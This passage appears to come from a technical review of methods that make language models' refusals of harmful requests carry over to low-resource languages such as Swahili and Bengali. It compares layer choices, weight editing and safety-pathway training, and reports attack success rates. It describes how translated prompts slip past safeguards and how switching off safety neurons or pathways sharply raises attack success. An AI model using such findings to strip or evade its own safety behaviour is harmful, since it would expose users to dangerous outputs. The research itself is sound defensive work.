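To test the choice of layer, Yang and colleagues also trained LASA's classifier at two layers near Llama's input and two near its output. ASR rose towards both ends. At the final layer it was 8.0%, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for KTO, the best baseline. A poor classifier may be worse than none because the model learns to rely on its warnings and answers normally when they are missing. They didn't test the layers next to the bottleneck, so their results show that the middle is better than the ends but not that layer 14 is better than layer 12 or 16.

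Bu and colleagues applied the MLC loss at different layers of Qwen 2.5 7B. The safety rate and pairwise agreement rose with depth and were highest in the last layers. Accuracy on MMMLU-lite, a knowledge test in 14 languages, was better when the loss acted on middle-to-late layers than when it acted on the final layer. Using the final layer, their default, reduced accuracy to 52.66%, from 55.16% for the original model. English knowledge hardly changed, whichever layer they used.

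Liu and Niehues tried their contrastive loss at three layers of Llama 3 8B. The table shows average scores in the transfer languages and the standard deviation of the gains across those languages.

| Layer with the loss | Slot filling, F1 | Standard deviation | Translation from English, COMET | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | – | 79.6 | – |
| 8 (bottom) | 58.0 | 2.9 | 80.1 | 5.6 |
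| 16 (middle) | 61.7 | 2.6 | 80.7 | 3.7 |
| 32 (top) | 62.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 4.2 |

Aligning the top layer gave the best slot-filling score, but its lead over the middle layer is small enough to be chance, and its gains were less even across languages. Aligning the bottom layer made slot filling worse than no alignment. Alignment spread furthest when the loss was applied at the middle layer, which raised retrieval accuracy there and at several layers below. Applying the loss at the top raised retrieval accuracy mainly at the final layer, and applying it at the bottom raised it little anywhere.

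| | LASA | MLC loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| Effect at the layer | Reads harmfulness | Pulls all translations onto one line | Pulls a translation closer than other sentences |
| Result in the middle | Lowest ASR, 2.8% | Less safe than at the top, better multilingual knowledge | F1 of 61.7, most even gains |
| Result at the top | ASR of 8.0% | Highest safety, weaker multilingual knowledge | F1 of 62.0, less even gains |
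| Result near the bottom | Higher ASR than at the bottleneck | Smallest safety gains | F1 of 58.0 |

### Why the best layer may differ

The explanation below fits all three results, but it is an interpretation. The experiments used different models, data and tests, and none compared two methods at the same layer of the same model.

LASA's classifier uses the model's hidden states without changing them. If it is trained on English, Chinese and Korean, it can recognize a harmful Swahili prompt only at layers where the model already represents that prompt much like its translations, so the bottleneck is the best place for it. The MLC and contrastive losses make representations more similar during training, so they can also be applied to layers where the representations initially differ widely between languages.

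At the final layer, the MLC loss also affects the answer directly, because the last token's vector there determines the probabilities for the answer's first token. Qwen first rescales this vector to a standard length, so two prompts whose final vectors point the same way get the same probabilities. The MLC loss then works much like an output consistency loss on the first token, except that the vectors can still differ in directions its learned projection ignores. If the English answer starts with a refusal, the Swahili answer will tend to start the same way, perhaps in English. Bu and colleagues found that their model often answered low-resource prompts in English. When they removed the projection, so that the loss acted on the whole vector, accuracy on MMMLU-lite fell further, to 47.35%.

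When a loss acts on a middle layer, the later layers can still turn similar hidden states into different decisions. This could explain why the MLC loss improves safety less when it is applied there.

Liu and Niehues's use of mean pooling may explain why the contrastive loss did less damage in the top layer. Most of the vectors averaged there serve to predict the next word within the sentence. Only the last would predict the start of an answer, so the loss puts little constraint on the answer's first token. The contrastive loss also stops pulling a sentence and its translation together once they are clearly closer to each other than to the other sentences.

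Which layer works best also depends on the test. A model can refuse correctly even after losing a lot of information about the language, because a refusal is a single decision. Knowledge questions and slot filling need more of that information, and late layers seem to hold much of it. Han and colleagues, for example, found that steering toward culturally specific answers works best at deeper layers. An alignment loss at the final layer can therefore give the best result on a safety test and a poor one on a knowledge test.

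A direct test would be to apply the MLC loss and LASA's classifier to each layer of one model and count how often the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts.

### Which layers the loss changes

A loss computed at one layer can change only that layer and the ones below it, because the layers above don't affect the loss. If the loss is at layer 8 of Llama, all the alignment has to come from changes to the first eight layers, whereas a loss at the final layer can spread the changes over all 32.

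In *AlignFreeze*, Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when alignment can change only half of the layers in three encoders, DistilMBERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. They aligned each encoder with a contrastive loss that brings together the vectors of words that are translations of each other. They then fine-tuned all the layers on a task in English and tested the encoder in other languages. They did this for four tasks: labelling parts of speech, recognizing names, drawing logical inferences and answering questions.

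The table shows how many of the 273 combinations of encoder, task and language had a score that differed by more than one standard deviation from the score with fine-tuning alone.

| Layers that alignment could change | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 125 | 66 |
| Upper half only | 135 | 43 |
| Lower half only | 115 | 73 |

(The paper gives the total in the first row as 64, but its separate entries add up to 66.)

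Aligning only the lower half gave the worst results, which fits the poor slot-filling results from applying a contrastive loss at layer 8. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the lower layers handle basic features of language, which alignment can damage. Freezing these layers helped most with part-of-speech tagging, where no language got worse on any of the three encoders. It did not help XLM-R with question answering, where the score fell from 61.2 to 59.4 when alignment could change all layers and to 59.1 when the lower half stayed frozen. Encoders don't have to write an answer in the right language, so these results may understate the risk of changing the top layers of a generative model.

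Results from speech translation point to such a risk. *POTSA* (2025) describes a system that aligns languages inside a module between the speech input and the text decoder. Alignment worked best in the module's lower layers and worst when it covered several fixed layers or could reach the module's full depth. The suggested reason is that the translation loss mainly shapes the upper layers, so an alignment loss there competes with it. The module's lower layers receive speech that another network has already processed, so they are not comparable to the first layers of an encoder.

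Bandarkar and colleagues tried an even narrower restriction in their mixture-of-experts models, keeping the loss on router weights but training only the routers in the selected middle layers. The average score was lower than with full training in all 14 combinations of model and language. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from changing the hidden states that the routers receive. This evidence is indirect, because training less than 0.1% of the parameters also limits how much a model can learn from the new text.

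### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Research on how models process harmful prompts gives another reason to expect results to vary by layer. When Aziz and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction at different layers, refusals in high-resource languages fell most at layer 15 of Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. If the two papers number layers the same way, information about harm affects refusal most in Qwen and Llama four layers before the semantic bottleneck, where the languages group best by meaning.

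The signs of the model's decision are strongest in later layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders to study the same three models in eight languages. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks down a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features at the end of the prompt that predict whether the model will give a harmful answer, whereas LASA's classifier predicts whether the prompt itself is harmful.

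In Qwen and Gemma, the most predictive features were in the last third of the layers for every language. In Llama, this was true for five of the eight languages. But languages shared these features most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, and in the late layers of Qwen, so the success of the MLC loss in those late layers may be partly specific to Qwen. Bu and colleagues did not repeat their layer experiment on Gemma.

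English shared the fewest late-layer features with other languages in all three models. If English is the anchor, a loss on late layers may therefore have to move the other languages' representations a long way.

Safety features in late layers can also be closely tied to the language of the answer. In Llama and Qwen, many of them point in similar directions to the features that identify the language, while in Gemma the two are mostly separate. Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested whether this overlap matters by switching off five features linked to harmful answers while each model responded to Hindi prompts. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less Hindi. The share of fully fluent answers was 76.1% for Llama, 79.3% for Qwen and 95.4% for Gemma.

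Another experiment, at layer 19, switched off features linked to safe answers in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of answer lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, 5 in Gemma and less than 1 in Llama. This suggests that aligning safety features across languages in late layers could change the language of the answer, and that the risk varies a lot between models. The experiments used no low-resource languages, and each changed only a few features at one layer.

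### Choosing a layer in a new model

A developer can compute silhouette scores from translated prompts before any training. Bandarkar and colleagues take a similar approach with mixture-of-experts models. At each layer, they compare how much each expert contributes in English and in another language, then align a range of middle layers where the languages already use similar experts. Aligning only middle layers also saves computation, because the English sentence serves only as a target and their program stops processing it after the last aligned layer.

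*Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) instead chooses the layer by how much the English and Arabic predictions differ. At each layer, the method converts the last token's hidden state into word probabilities as if that layer were the final one, then calculates the KL divergence between the English and Arabic probabilities. The alignment loss acts on the first layer where this divergence is at least one standard deviation above its average across all layers.

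The silhouette rule therefore picks a layer where languages are already similar, while the divergence rule picks one where their predictions have started to differ strongly. A classifier like LASA's needs that similarity. A loss that pulls translations together might have more to correct where the predictions diverge, but testing this would require training the same model at each layer separately.

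## Aligning only the part of the representation that concerns harm

Training a model to match its whole hidden states to those for English changes more than refusal requires, and can remove information the model needs to answer in Swahili. A narrower approach matches only the way the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in English. Researchers have tried this by training on the distance between the two groups, by editing a few weights directly, and by training only the units that seem to produce refusals.

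### Copying the margin

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) reports that harmful prompts in English lie well away from the region of hidden-state space that harmless prompts occupy, while those in low-resource languages lie closer to it. The difference between the two distances, called the spatial margin gap, correlates strongly with the attack success rate (ASR). The paper's method, Multilingual Spatial Margin Gap-based Optimization (SMO), uses each example's gap as a training signal.

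As a simple illustration, take the margin to be the distance from a prompt to the average harmless prompt in the same language. Suppose a request about poisoning someone has a margin of 5 in English and 2 in Swahili, while a request for a scam email has margins of 4 and 3.5. The gaps are 3 and 0.5, so the poisoning request needs a much larger correction. A whole-prompt loss would instead compare the Swahili vector directly with the English one. With a margin, the two vectors can stay far apart as long as each is far enough from the harmless prompts in its own language. A larger margin alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the prompt could have moved away from the harmless average in any direction.

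On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, SMO reduced ASR in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to exactly zero. It preserved the models' original performance in English, and general multilingual performance stayed strong. The abstract gives no rates for false refusals or invalid answers, either of which could change how good these results look. Moving prompts away from the harmless region might also move harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. The low ASR may also partly reflect garbled answers, as with Qwen's Swahili in other tests. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, reports that models often fail to engage with prompts in those languages.

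Evidence on SMO's premise is mixed. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), harmful prompts in four African languages often fell outside the boundary that marks harmful prompts in English. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts separate nearly as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The choice of harmless prompts may matter, since *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that the separation weakens in low-resource languages when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

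### Editing the weights in one calculation

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) change the model without any training. They work on neurons, the units in each layer that multiply their inputs by a set of weights and add up the results. A neuron's output is called its activation.

The first step is to find safety neurons, which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. A neuron qualifies if harmful prompts raise its average activation unusually far compared with other neurons in its layer, or if its activations on the two kinds of prompt differ by more than one standard deviation on average.

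Amplifying the English safety neurons made answers safer in several languages, but unevenly. High-resource languages share many of their safety neurons, while low-resource languages share fewer. Liang and colleagues conclude that amplification can strengthen the wrong pattern in a low-resource language. They therefore edit the weights so that a harmful Bengali prompt produces roughly the same activations as its English version.

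At one layer, let the rows of X be the inputs to the safety neurons from harmful prompts in low-resource languages, and the rows of H the inputs from harmless prompts. Let D be the gap between the activations that English produces and those that X currently produces. The edit Δ is the change in the neurons' weights that minimizes

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖HΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The first term is small when the edit closes the gap to English. The second is small when the edit leaves harmless prompts alone, and the third keeps the edit itself small. The formula ignores the nonlinear function that the model applies to each weighted sum, which allows an exact solution:

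Δ = (XᵀX + γHᵀH + λI)⁻¹ XᵀD

Liang and colleagues then replace this edit with its best approximation at a chosen low rank, which changes the weights in only a few independent directions. This should avoid fitting too many numbers to a small set of example prompts.

### The null-space term in a small example

The null space of H is the set of edits Δ for which HΔ = 0. Such an edit does not affect the harmless prompts in the sample, however much it changes the harmful ones.

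Suppose a safety neuron takes two inputs and has the weights (0.2, 0.3). A harmless prompt gives the inputs (1, 0), so the neuron's activation is 0.2. A harmful Swahili prompt gives the inputs (1, 1) and an activation of 0.5, while its English version gives an activation of 1.5. Adding (0.5, 0.5) to the weights would close the gap, but it would also raise the harmless activation to 0.7. Adding (0, 1) instead would also close the gap, but it would leave the harmless activation at 0.2 because (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0, which means that this edit lies in the null space of the harmless input.

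The term is a penalty whose strength depends on γ, although Liang and colleagues call it a constraint. The table shows the solution for this example with λ = 0.1.

| γ | Change in weights | Harmful Swahili prompt (target 1.5) | Harmless prompt (originally 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.476, 0.476) | 1.45 | 0.68 |
| 1 | (0.076, 0.840) | 1.42 | 0.28 |
| 10 | (0.009, 0.901) | 1.41 | 0.21 |

Penalizing changes to the representations of harmless prompts is more practical than forbidding any change, because with enough varied prompts, every edit may change at least one representation.

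The protection covers only prompts that resemble the harmless sample. For example, a question about storing bleach safely might have the inputs (1, 0.8). The edit in the last row raises its activation from 0.44 to 1.17, most of the way to the level of a harmful prompt. Liang and colleagues took their harmless sample from NaturalReasoning, a set of reasoning questions, so it probably gives little protection to questions like this one.

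### Results of weight editing

The test used 313 harmful prompts in eight languages (English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew). The prompts used to compute the edit were different but in the same languages, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a new language. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for the original model, the edited model, MPO (the method of Zhao and colleagues), and MPO followed by the edit.

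| Model | Eight languages: original / edit / MPO / both | Bengali: original / edit / MPO / both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 / 17.5 / 19.5 / 13.0 | 57.2 / 46.0 / 48.6 / 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7 / 6.5 / 9.3 / 5.4 | 35.1 / 20.8 / 29.1 / 18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24.6 / 13.0 / 4.0 / 3.9 | 58.1 / 48.6 / 17.3 / 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25.7 / 8.9 / 7.5 / 2.4 | 50.2 / 35.8 / 21.4 / 8.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.3 / 5.0 / 3.4 / 1.2 | 31.3 / 19.2 / 8.0 / 3.5 |

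The edit did better than MPO on both Llama models and worse on the Qwen models, including two older ones that are not in the table. It seems most useful when added to MPO, since the combination had the lowest average on every model.

On all three Qwen 2.5 models, the edit reduced unsafe answers by the smallest proportion in Bengali, the language that had the most to begin with. On the 7B model, unsafe answers fell by 39% in Bengali and by 65% across the other seven languages. On both Llama models, unsafe answers in Hebrew increased slightly.

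General ability changed little on the larger models. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 32.0% to 31.6% on school mathematics in several languages and from 49.4% to 49.2% on multilingual knowledge. Smaller Qwen models had the largest losses, about 2.5 points.

In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, leaving out the harmless prompts lowered accuracy in mathematics from 18.4% to 11.0% but barely changed ASR (17.3% instead of 17.5%). The rank hardly mattered, as ASR stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% for ranks from 4 to 512. A different way of choosing safety neurons gave an ASR of 14.9%, slightly better than the paper's own method. Different sets of neurons can therefore work, so the success of the edit is weak evidence that the model handles harm in these particular neurons.

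Liang and colleagues did not measure false refusals. They did not test Swahili or any other African language, or any model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Finding the units that produce refusals

Pathway-targeted training applies ordinary gradient training to only a small part of the model. It builds on *Who Transfers Safety?*, in which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons in the attention part of each layer, where tokens exchange information. When they switched off these neurons in Qwen3-8B, the average attack success rate on translated prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 15.6% to 41.5%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it nearly unchanged, at 15.4%. They then trained only the English safety neurons, less than 0.6% of the parameters, on 802 harmful prompts with safe answers, translated into the other languages.

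Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that single neurons are too small a unit, because a refusal depends on signals that pass from layer to layer. They look for pathways, which are connected safety neurons in neighbouring layers, in the feed-forward part of the model, where each token's vector is processed separately. For each language, they do the following:

1. They run 802 harmful prompts with refusals and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers through the model. In each layer, they keep the neurons that rank in the top 3% for their influence on the refusals but not in the top 3% for the normal answers.
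2. They connect two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if the neurons tend to be active together on harmful prompts and the link is weaker on ordinary ones.
3. They also set a neuron's activation to its average on ordinary prompts and connect it to any safety neuron in the next layer that changes unusually strongly as a result.

The connections from the last two steps form the language's safety pathways. Those that also appear in English are its shared pathways.

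Setting the pathway neurons to their ordinary averages raised ASR on the translated AdvBench prompts from 32.5% to 82.7% on Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to equally many random pathways gave an ASR of 32.7%. A stricter control disabled neurons outside the pathways that had similar individual influence on refusals. This raised ASR by 9 points, compared with 61 for the pathway neurons in the same experiment, which is good evidence that the connections identify something that ranking single neurons misses.

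### Training only the pathways

For training, Miao and colleagues translate harmful English prompts and their safe answers, then use the ordinary SFT loss on all the languages. The only change is in the update:

new parameters = old parameters − η (m × gradient)

η is the step size, and m is 1 for parameters in the English safety pathways and 0 for all others. The method has no term for disagreement between translations. It relies on Swahili and English using some of the same parameters.

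Miao and colleagues estimate how much this helps Swahili. If e and s are the gradients of the English and Swahili losses on the shared pathway parameters, one small step changes the Swahili loss by approximately

−η (e · s + α‖s‖²)

The first part is the effect of English training. It is positive only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so overlap between the pathways is not enough for English training to help. The second part comes from the Swahili answers themselves, with weight α.

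The next table shows ASR on MultiJail in percent. The average covers English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B: average / Bengali / Swahili | Llama 3.1 8B: average / Bengali / Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.32 / 20.32 / 14.60 | 34.92 / 49.52 / 37.78 |
| SFT | 11.17 / 23.17 / 12.38 | 25.02 / 31.75 / 39.37 |
| DPO | 11.49 / 23.82 / 13.33 | 17.08 / 22.86 / 37.14 |
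| MPO | 7.36 / 16.51 / 7.94 | 6.22 / 12.38 / 10.79 |
| Safety neurons (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.30 / 4.14 / 5.38 | 5.27 / 10.03 / 8.73 |
| Safety pathways | 2.29 / 4.13 / 2.86 | 4.58 / 10.79 / 5.71 |

Pathway training had the lowest average on both models, but it beat safety neurons only narrowly and did slightly worse than them in Bengali on Llama. Differences of this size are hard to trust because the judge, GPT-4o, is less reliable in these languages. It agreed with a second judge, Llama Guard 3, on 97% of answers in English but on only 67% in Bengali and 65% in Swahili.

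Some of the baseline figures may also come from another evaluation. For Llama, the English and Swahili figures for the original model and MPO match those of Zhao and colleagues to two decimal places. If Miao and colleagues reused them, the rows of the table may not all have been judged by the same rules.

### Does it matter which parameters change?

Miao and colleagues also compared pathway training with training other parts of the model. The results are average MultiJail ASRs, in percent, over a larger set of languages.

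| Parameters trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.93 | 28.11 | 31.91 |
| Random pathways, same number | 9.61 | 26.94 | 8.96 |
| All | 8.70 | 24.48 | 8.89 |
| Adapter, about 1% of model size | 2.54 | 24.90 | 5.94 |
| English safety pathways (0.46–0.71%) | 2.54 | 8.29 | 4.97 |

On Llama, training random pathways achieved most of the improvement, so the data mattered more than which parameters were trained. On Gemma, training an ordinary adapter worked exactly as well as training the safety pathways. The choice of parameters was decisive only on Qwen3-8B. The runs that trained an adapter or all parameters also used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data, so they don't isolate the effect of that choice.

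The value of translated answers varied just as much. When Miao and colleagues trained the pathways on English data alone, MultiJail ASR was 3.87% on Gemma, compared with 2.29% with all languages. On Qwen3-8B it was 23.39%, compared with 8.29%. (The original Qwen figure is uncertain. The paper gives it as 15.17% in two tables and 28.11% in another, and the lower number has probably swapped places with the one for AdvBench.)

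Safety also improved in languages without training data. Miao and colleagues ran five experiments on Gemma, each time leaving one language out of training and then testing the model in that language. The average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. Afrikaans improved least, from 4.44% to 2.86%. Bengali's rate fell from 13.02% to 7.30% but was still the highest.

Unlike Liang and colleagues, they measured false refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% on Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% on Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% on Qwen3-8B, the model that depended most on the method. All these rates are multiples of 0.4%, which fits the 250 harmless prompts in the English original, so the test was probably in English only. Refusals of exam questions in several languages stayed below 0.6%, but such questions rarely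 sound harmful. It is still unknown how often the trained models refuse harmless but suspicious-sounding requests in Swahili.

### Comparison with aligning whole prompts

All these methods need harmful prompts, as does the multilingual consistency (MLC) loss of Bu and colleagues, which aligns whole prompts. They differ in whether they also need answers and in how much of the model they change. A dash marks details missing from the SMO abstract.

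| | Text in the target languages | Parameters changed | False refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMO | Harmful and harmless prompts | – | – | Strong, no figures in the abstract |
| Weight editing | Harmful and harmless prompts | Weights of safety neurons | Not measured | Qwen 2.5 7B, multilingual knowledge: 49.4% → 49.2% |
| Pathway training | Harmful prompts with safe answers | 0.46–0.71% | Qwen3-8B, probably English only: 1.6% → 5.6% | Llama 3.1 8B, multilingual knowledge: 51.9% → 51.4% |
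| MLC loss | Harmful prompts | All | Not measured | Qwen 2.5 7B, multilingual knowledge: 55.2% → 52.7% |

The narrower methods seem to reduce general ability less, although the knowledge tests cover different languages. Pathway training needs a translated answer for every translated prompt, so it lacks the main advantage of parallel-prompt losses.

Their ASRs cannot be compared directly with those for the MLC loss. Before any training, Gemma 2 9B had an average MultiJail ASR of 4.38% in Bu and colleagues' tests and 12.32% in Miao and colleagues' tests. The two averages share four of their five languages, so most of the difference must come from how the researchers ran and judged the tests. The same problem affects comparisons with LASA, Yang and colleagues' method, which also relies on information about harm.

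Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, provide a direct comparison, though on models that take images as well as text. They find neurons that respond to harm in both images and text, and in English and at least one other language. They then train only those neurons, about 0.03% of the parameters, on English safety data. The table shows the ASR, in percent, averaged over Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish.

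| Model | Harm mainly in the text: original / MLC / shared neurons | Harm mainly in the image: original / MLC / shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.82 / 10.55 / 5.73 | 29.83 / 10.58 / 6.09 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 14.65 / 4.95 / 2.80 | 24.01 / 14.09 / 5.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.43 / 10.09 / 5.86 | 27.71 / 17.20 / 8.07 |

The shared neurons gave a lower average ASR than the MLC loss in all six comparisons. In English, however, the MLC loss did better on all three models when the harm was mainly in the text, with an ASR of 4.30% on Gemma compared with 12.50% for the shared neurons. All six languages are high-resource, so the experiment doesn't show which approach would work better in Swahili or Bengali.

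## Whether alignment on harmless text brings refusal with it

The methods that have improved refusals in low-resource languages all train on harmful prompts, but benign parallel text is much easier to collect. If training uses only harmless sentences to bring a model's English and Swahili hidden states together, does the model then refuse more harmful requests in Swahili?

A brief search found no published experiment that tests whether aligning a model on harmless text in different languages also transfers refusal between them. Liu and Niehues aligned models on benign text but did not test refusals. Bu and colleagues measured safety, but their multilingual consistency (MLC) loss compared translations of safety prompts. Qin and colleagues also trained on safety prompts, taken from XSafety, which has 2,800 in each of ten languages.

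Miao and colleagues come closest to testing this with the models they trained on English data alone. On translated AdvBench prompts, this training lowered Gemma 2 9B's average attack success rate (ASR) from 3.80% to 1.16%, a fall of about 70%, as on MultiJail. Refusals can therefore spread to other languages without any training text in those languages. But the English data consisted of harmful requests and refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether harmless text would have the same effect. The best evidence for now is indirect, from research on why refusals fail in low-resource languages.

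### An offset or a smaller gap

A prompt's harmfulness score is its position along the harmfulness direction. Suppose a model refuses every prompt that scores 2 or more, and that in English harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones score 0. The table shows two ways Swahili scores could lead the model not to refuse harmful prompts. The last column shows the scores after a correction that gives harmless Swahili prompts the same score as harmless English ones.

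| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Gap | Harmful / harmless after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Swahili with an offset | 1.5 | −2.5 | 4 | 4 / 0 |
| Swahili with a smaller gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0 |

With an offset, every Swahili score is 2.5 lower than its English counterpart. Harmless text is enough to reveal the offset, because harmless Swahili prompts score −2.5 instead of 0. If alignment adds 2.5 to every Swahili score, harmful Swahili prompts reach 4 and the model refuses them, even though the training data contained no harmful prompts.

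When the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is smaller in Swahili, harmless prompts already have the same score in both languages, so training on harmless text has no difference to correct. Harmful Swahili prompts keep their score of 1, and the model keeps answering them. To restore refusals, training would have to move harmful and harmless Swahili prompts further apart.

A language can have both problems. After the correction, harmless Swahili prompts score 0 and harmful ones have a score equal to the Swahili gap, so the model refuses the harmful prompts if that gap is at least 2. In this example, the correction restores refusals even when the gap is only half as large as in English.

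The example assumes that alignment only learns to add a constant, but real training could do more. Encyclopedia sentences mention poisons, weapons and fraud, so aligning them might improve how the model represents these subjects in Swahili and also widen the gap.

### Lower scores in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues argue that models usually represent harm in low-resource languages but often don't use that representation to refuse. They tested how well the harmfulness direction from high-resource languages separates harmful from harmless prompts in all 23 languages. They measured separation by AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, including several in which the model refused few harmful prompts.

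A high AUC shows that information about harm is present, but an offset and a smaller gap can produce the same AUC. Adding 2.5 to every score or dividing every score by 4 doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so the AUC stays the same. The AUC falls only if the gap shrinks relative to the spread of the scores. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 4 gives an AUC of 0.998, a gap of 2 gives 0.92 and a gap of 1 gives 0.76. An AUC of 0.85 then means a gap of about 1.5, which is too small for the correction to restore refusals in the example.

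Harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages, but the paper's main text doesn't give average scores for harmful and harmless prompts in each language, so we can't calculate how much of the drop is an offset. When Aziz and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states, many refusals came back, but low-resource languages needed more of it than high-resource ones. Either problem would produce this result, because a harmful prompt must be raised to reach 2 whether it starts at 1.5 or at 1.

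They then built a gate that uses a small classifier on the hidden state at one layer. If the classifier flags the prompt as harmful, the program adds a fixed amount of the harmfulness direction. Otherwise, it removes the direction. One version of the gate used only data from high-resource languages, and another also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, averaged over six low-resource languages.

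| Model | No gate | Gate with high-resource data | Gate with target-language prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

On Qwen and Gemma, a gate that used no text in low-resource languages achieved most of the improvement. On Llama, it worsened results until the researchers added prompts in the target language. With target-language prompts added, Qwen refused 56.6% of harmful prompts in Swahili, up from 22.9%, and 10.4% of harmless ones, up from 9.0%.

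Among the harmful prompts that still got no refusal, the classifier had missed 93.7% on Gemma, about half on Llama and 32.2% on Qwen. Gemma therefore usually refused once it got the push, but Qwen got the push on the other 67.8% of its prompts and still didn't refuse. A high harmfulness score does not guarantee that Qwen will refuse in a low-resource language, so even a perfect correction of the scores might leave it answering many harmful requests.

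Aziz and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether a correction for one low-resource language works for another. They added examples from one language to the classifier's training data, then tested it on that language and on the others. On Gemma, the average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.912 for the same language and 0.908 for other languages. On Llama, it was 0.804 for the same language and 0.628 for others. If alignment behaves like this classifier, benign text in a few low-resource languages might therefore help other languages more on Gemma than on Llama.

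### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

The harmless prompts in those tests were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in subject and style, so a classifier can separate the two without representing harm very well. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda tested whether the separation holds when the harmless prompts sound dangerous.

They trained a simple classifier on the last-token hidden states of English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The easy test compared harmful requests from AdvBench with ordinary instructions. The hard test took both harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest, where the harmless ones resemble harmful requests. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one, so the easy test contains superficial clues. The table shows the classifier's AUC for six of the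 ten languages.

| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B: easy / hard | Aya Expanse 8B: easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.998 |
| Spanish | 1.000 / 0.990 | 0.999 / 0.992 |
| Hindi | 1.000 / 0.931 | 0.999 / 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 / 0.791 | 0.977 / 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 / 0.786 | 0.983 / 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 / 0.561 | 0.912 / 0.547 |

On Qwen, the AUC fell by 0.20 to 0.42 in the three low-resource languages and by at most 0.07 in the others. In Amharic, the classifier did little better than chance on the hard test. Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm gets worse in low-resource languages, which suggests a smaller gap.

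Besides their harmless prompts, the two tests differ in their harmful prompts and in the layer the classifier reads. For each test, Balani and Panda used whichever layer worked best in English, which on Qwen was layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. They also describe even the "harmful" half of the hard set as safe requests, but this is probably a wording error, since the prompt counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

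Translation errors may explain part of the drop. XSTest includes harmless questions that depend on a double meaning, such as how to kill a computer process, and a translator that picks the word for killing a person changes the question. Balani and Panda checked quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same on this check, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and 0.019 in Vietnamese. But the check could miss the errors that matter most here, because a wrongly translated "kill" can come back as "kill".

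Tokenization is another possible cause. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and about one in Chinese. After Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality and tokenization, a language's resource level was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the drop. Nine languages are too few to separate these causes.

Whatever its cause, the result suggests that restoring refusals could also increase false refusals. Suppose a model refuses prompts that score above 2. In English, harmless prompts that sound dangerous score 1, so the model answers them. In Swahili, they score 0, while harmful prompts score 1.5 and plainly harmless ones score −2.5. Adding 2.5 to every Swahili score would restore refusals of harmful prompts, but it would also raise the dangerous-sounding ones to 2.5, and the model would refuse those too.

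### How much of the gap survives

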